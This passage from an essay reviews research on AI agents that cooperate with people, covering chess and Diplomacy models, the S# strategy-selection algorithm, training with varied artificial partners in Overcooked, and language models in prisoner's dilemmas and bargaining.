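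For a modeller, the strategies matter more than the overall cooperation rate. When people could chat before every round, tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, best described 40 per cent of those with human partners and none of those with the machine. Unconditional cooperation best described 15 per cent of people with human partners and 40 per cent with the machine. These labels are uncertain, because a partner who rarely defects gives people few chances to show how they would respond. The same lack of evidence is a problem for a machine that relies on human-human data, because its model could predict the cooperation rate well and still be wrong about what happens after the machine defects.

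### Chess and Diplomacy

Much of this difficulty disappears when a machine plays only one game and its designers have a large record of people playing it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a chess program designed to make the move a human would make. Designers can set it to different levels of skill, and it matched human moves much more often than earlier chess programs did. *Maia-2* (2024) combines these levels in a single model. Chess suits this approach because the rules never change and every move is on record. But chess players are pure opponents, so a good model of them need not represent promises or trust.

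Diplomacy is closer to the problem of cooperation. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and move at the same time, and they need allies to make progress. A program that only imitates people plays worse than they do, while one that only plans makes moves people would not expect. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) combines the two. Its planner maximises

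expected payoff − w × KL divergence from a policy that imitates people

where the weight w sets how closely it stays to human play. The best choice under this rule multiplies the human probability of each action by exp(payoff/w). Suppose people choose action A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and B is worth 0.1 more. At a weight of 1, the program chooses B 22 per cent of the time. At 0.1 it does so 40 per cent of the time, and at 0.001 practically always. This is quantal response with human habits in place of random choice as the starting point.

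With a weight of 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and played considerably better. With a weight of 0.001, it was at least as strong as planners that ignore human habits, and it still predicted human moves far better than those planners did. The planner can therefore correct some of the imitator's mistakes without playing in ways no human partner would recognise.

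Cicero, a program Meta introduced in 2022, uses this kind of planning and also negotiates with other players in ordinary language. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Cicero won 20 of 24 games of Diplomacy against groups that included two to four people. Winning at Diplomacy is weaker evidence of cooperation than a high score in *Overcooked*, because a player can win at an ally's expense. Players who knew that a computer might be present could often tell which opponents were machines, so they could still have played differently against Cicero than against a person, despite its human-like moves and messages.

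Maia and Cicero show that accurate models of human play are possible when there is enough data from the game itself. But each model is specific to its game. Maia needs a chess position as input and Cicero needs a Diplomacy map, so neither could supply the probability that the machine in the stag hunt lacked.

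## Building a cooperative machine without a general human model

A designer who can't get that probability can try to build a machine that doesn't need it. The machine could start with several strategies and learn which one suits its partner. It could practise with many artificial partners or in many situations, so that a new person or task differs less from what it has already met. It could also talk to its partner. Researchers have tried all of these approaches with real people.

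### Choosing among ready-made strategies

Crandall and colleagues call their first three requirements generality, flexibility and learning speed. Flexibility includes deterring a partner who would exploit the machine and winning over one who distrusts it. The requirements are hard to combine, because programs that learn a strategy from scratch often need thousands of rounds, even in simple games. Their program, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), starts with complete strategies and mainly has to learn which to use:

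1. From the rules and payoffs, it computes a set of strategies called experts. Leaders push for a particular outcome, followers go along with a partner who is pushing for one, and one expert is a simple learning algorithm.
2. It estimates the most each expert could earn per round, and keeps those that reach its aspiration level, which is the payoff it currently treats as achievable.
3. It narrows these down to experts that fit the partner's latest proposal. If none fits, it ignores the proposal.
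4. It picks an expert by a rule that looks for a satisfactory payoff instead of the best one, and sends messages that explain the expert's plan.
5. It follows the expert for m rounds, updates its aspiration level and its experts, and returns to step 2.

If R is the average payoff over those m rounds, the update is

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × R

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the aspiration level starts at 3. One expert aims for mutual cooperation, worth 3 a round, and another for taking turns to exploit each other, worth 2.5. At first only mutual cooperation is good enough. If the partner keeps defecting, the program earns about 1 a round, and with λᵐ at 0.8 its aspiration level falls to 2.6 and then to 2.28. Taking turns now qualifies too. If the partner has just proposed it, it becomes the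 only candidate, because mutual cooperation doesn't fit the proposal.

S++ is an earlier version of the program, without the messages and step 3. Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms on the 144 types of two-by-two game, using six measures of success and games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ came first or second on every measure at every length. A generous form of tit-for-tat had an average rank of about 15, because it works well in prisoner's dilemmas but not in most other games.

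The partners in that comparison were all programs. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) had tested S++ with 58 people, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Each person played four games of at least 50 rounds without knowing who the partner was. S++ earned about as much with human partners as people did with each other. But in chicken, two copies of S++ each began by trying to make the other give way, and sometimes they hadn't reached a compromise after 50 rounds. So S++ learns quickly for a program but can still be slow by human standards.

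Crandall and colleagues then tested S# in three studies with 220 people and 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a third game, again without knowing whether their partner was a person. In some conditions, players could send messages from a fixed list of 19. Without messages, people did not cooperate often with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair, although the study had only 36 pairings of each kind.

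Pairs of S# copies cooperated considerably more than pairs of people did. Many people defected after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own earnings, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as the programs if they had kept cooperating and kept their promises.

Messages also helped in a more complicated game, where two players take turns picking blocks until each has three. An obvious fair division gives both players 18 points, but they average 25 each if they alternate between a set worth 40 and a set worth 10. An early version of S# that sent messages but couldn't respond to them still earned much more when playing with people than it did without messages, so some of the benefit comes just from telling people the plan.

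S# has played only five games with people. It also needs to know the payoffs to compute its experts, and a designer often won't know what an outcome is worth to the partner. Participants weren't told that S# was a machine. In a later experiment, people cooperated less with S++ when they knew it was a machine, although they couldn't send messages in that experiment.

### Practising with many artificial partners

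A program that trains only with copies of itself tends to learn one way of doing a task and to fail with anyone who does it differently. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) addressed this with fictitious co-play, a method that trains a machine with a varied group of programs. They first trained 32 programs separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: one untrained, one half as good as the final version, and one fully trained. They then trained a new machine to do well with all 96 versions, which no longer learned, so the new machine had to adapt to them.

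Separate training gives partners different habits, such as which way they walk round a counter, and the saved versions differ in skill. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in the *Overcooked* kitchens with partners the machine had not trained with.

| Test partner | All 96 partners | 32 fully trained partners | 32 fully trained partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
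| Varied self-trained programs | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained program | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the weaker partners cut the score with the human imitator by more than half. Varying the partners' network designs made up for only part of the drop.

Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with machines trained in different ways. The machine trained by fictitious co-play had the highest average score, and people preferred it to all the others, including one trained with a model cloned from human play. People stood still surprisingly often, which fully trained partners rarely do. Practice with weak partners may have prepared the machine for this.

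This result doesn't show that human data are useless. The cloned human was a weak baseline because it was trained on half of only five recorded games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues also used a second clone to choose which machines to test with people, so human data had some influence on that choice, though not on the machines' training.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite ranking in a harder kitchen, where players could make onion or tomato soup. There, a machine trained with a cloned human did better with real people than machines trained directly with any of three simulated populations.

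One method trains the machine with generated partners. One network summarises a recorded game as a short list of numbers that represents the player's style, and another turns such a list back into behaviour. Drawing new lists produces an unlimited supply of partners, including some with styles between those in the recordings. In tests with 80 people, training with partners generated from the best simulated population, rather than with the population itself, raised the score from 64 to 88 in the harder of two kitchens. Another population had never learned to use tomatoes, and the partners generated from it didn't use them either. The best results in both kitchens came from training the generator on a lot of simulated play and then using a few human recordings to steer it towards human styles.

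*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* identifies the problem behind partners who never use tomatoes. If every practice partner learns to maximise the game's reward, the machine never trains with one that has a different goal. In one of the paper's kitchens, onion soup was the quickest way to score, so all the practice partners made it. The remedy was to give half the partners hidden rewards of their own, with random bonuses and penalties for events such as picking up a tomato.

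With a scripted partner that added only tomatoes, the resulting machine scored 278, while three machines without such practice partners scored between 16 and 23. In a test with 60 volunteers, it added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.4 times per game on average, and the other machines never did.

The paper proves that for any fixed way of playing there is a hidden reward that would produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar flexibility to argue that an observer cannot identify one true goal. Here the flexibility is useful, because the machine only has to be prepared for many possible goals. But in practice the designer still has to list the events people might care about, and the machine gets no practice with preferences about anything else.

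### Practising in many situations

All of these machines learned one kitchen at a time. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a machine in a vast number of kitchens by self-play, with itself as its only partner.

In a simple game that illustrates the idea, two players on a grid have to reach different green squares. If the grid never changes, a self-trained pair can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when a new partner has learned the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every time, no such rule works, and the program gains more from tracking where its partner is going. A program trained this way scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid it had never seen, where a player who adapted perfectly would have scored 0.955.

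Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different *Overcooked* kitchens in which the players can make soup. They tested machines with new artificial partners in 100 unseen kitchens. Fictitious co-play and E3T, a program that trains with a partly random partner and learns to predict that partner's moves, scored zero in all of them. Both had trained in a single kitchen, where a machine can succeed by learning sequences such as "walk to the third square from the left". The machine trained across kitchens did much better. Extra training in one kitchen improved its play there but made it worse in new ones.

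Eighty people then played in two standard kitchens where the competitors had trained but the cross-kitchen machine had not. The cross-kitchen machine scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. Jha and colleagues suggest that this was partly because it adapts to people even when they play badly. People rated it a better partner than either competitor, although its lead over E3T was significant only for a version with extra training in the test kitchen. It also bumped into people least often.

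There were many new kitchens, but their variety was limited. They all had the same rules and rewards, and the generator took their walls from the five standard kitchens. Moving to a new kitchen is therefore more like moving to new payoffs within one game family than moving to a new family. Even that can be difficult, since Jha and colleagues report that machines from an earlier attempt by Ruhdorfer and colleagues did poorly with new partners in new kitchens.

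In addition, both players in *Overcooked* always receive the same reward, so the machine loses little by giving way and nobody can gain by exploiting it. In a prisoner's dilemma, giving way would reduce the machine's reward, because some people take advantage of machines that always cooperate.

### Talking to the partner

A language model can play a new game without training in it, because the designer can give it the rules in words. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, chat greatly raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2. Without chat, 50 to 65 per cent of people cooperated in the first round, compared with 85 to 93 per cent when they could chat before every round. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten with or without chat. As with S#, the machine already had a cooperative plan, and people were more willing to join in once they could discuss it.

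People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. A machine that took every message literally would therefore be wrong about roughly half the threats. It would need some knowledge of people to know that their promises are more reliable than their threats.

Bargaining is a harder test of conversation because the two sides want different outcomes. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared human negotiators with several small language models. The seller's lowest acceptable price was $225,000, and the middle of the bargaining range was $230,000. People opened near the middle and settled there. Every model playing the buyer opened at exactly $225,000, and several models playing the seller revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the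 results may not apply to current ones.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models made cautious offers and accepted most of the offers they received, while people made concessions to be fair. The total gains from trade could still be similar, so a designer who checks only the total might miss the difference. Comparisons like these also can't show how a person would react to a model that negotiates this way.

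A machine could also ask its partner what she wants. In the kitchen with two soups, it could ask "onion or tomato?" and might then have to infer much less from her movements. Asking works only if there is time and if people know what they want and answer honestly. The prisoner's dilemma experiments provide little evidence about asking, since the payoff table already showed both players what each outcome was worth.

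Conversation doesn't help much if the machine can't do its share of the work. In *DuoCook* (2026), five language models that can process images completed between 7.5 and 35 per cent of orders in 20 simulated kitchens. One model controlled both cooks, so failure to predict a partner can't explain the missed orders.

### What these machines still assume about people

Crandall and colleagues say that S# succeeds "without complex opponent modeling". It doesn't need an estimate of how often people in general cooperate, but its design still relies on assumptions about them. A leader strategy works only if the partner would rather give way than continue the conflict. Step 3 relies on a partner's proposal helping to predict what she will do. Crandall and colleagues also had to choose messages that people would understand. According to Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, even S++ selects its experts partly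 by reasoning over several models of its opponent.

A group of practice partners comes even closer to a human model. Picking one of the 96 partners in fictitious co-play at random gives each action a probability, so the group amounts to a behavioural model for that kitchen. In this model, a third of partners are complete beginners and nobody prefers tomatoes for their own sake, but Strouse and colleagues didn't fit it to people. They acknowledge that researchers' biases can affect the choice of partners, and that the method may work badly when a task's reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

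When a machine is trained across kitchens, its designers don't have to choose its partners because it plays only with copies of itself, which always have the same goal. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it is hard to say it has no human model. Its designers may add further assumptions, for example by telling it to balance its own interests against the common interest.

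Some recent work returns to predicting the partner explicitly. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a language model to write one set of rules for predicting the partner and another for choosing the machine's action. *NestRL* (2026) trains machines and compares them with a language model that must predict its partner's intentions before it plans.

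Supporters of these methods can reply that their assumptions are much weaker than those of a full predictive model. Suppose 5 per cent of people insist on tomato soup. A forecaster has to estimate that share roughly, but a machine that has practised with some tomato lovers only has to recognise one when it meets her. It can therefore succeed even if half its practice partners loved tomatoes. Results from the machine trained with hidden rewards support this argument. Its designers gave half its partners unusual preferences because this worked well, without any evidence that half of people have them, and volunteers still preferred the machine.

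I find this reply convincing when the machine has time to observe its partner. But in a stag hunt that people play only once, the machine has to act before it can observe anything. S# would have to rely on its starting aspiration and its initial estimates of what each strategy can earn, and a machine trained with varied partners would treat the person like the average of those partners. Both approaches would rest on assumptions about people that no human data support. These methods mostly rely on feedback instead of a forecast, so they are least reliable in initial play.

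Researchers could test whether a general human model is still worth building by comparing three machines in games that none of them was designed for. One would use a human model transferred from other games, one would use the methods above, and one would combine the two. The researchers should choose the games at random, tell people that their partner is a machine, and report the first round separately. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) takes a small step in this direction by extending *Overcooked* games to four minutes, partly to compare how well machines adapt during play.

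Liang and colleagues found that adding human data helped, but their recordings came from people playing *Overcooked*, so the result is weaker evidence about a game with no recordings. If the machine without a human model did as well as the others from the first round, a designer would have little reason to build a human model. If it caught up only after ten rounds, a human model would still be valuable for short encounters.

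The researchers should also test what happens when the assumptions are false, for example with partners who ignore messages, break their promises or want something other than the game's reward. Strouse and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the weaker practice partners. Scores fell sharply, which showed how much their machine depended on the assumption that partners differ in skill. If a machine still cooperated well after several such changes, the claim that it works without a human model would be much stronger.
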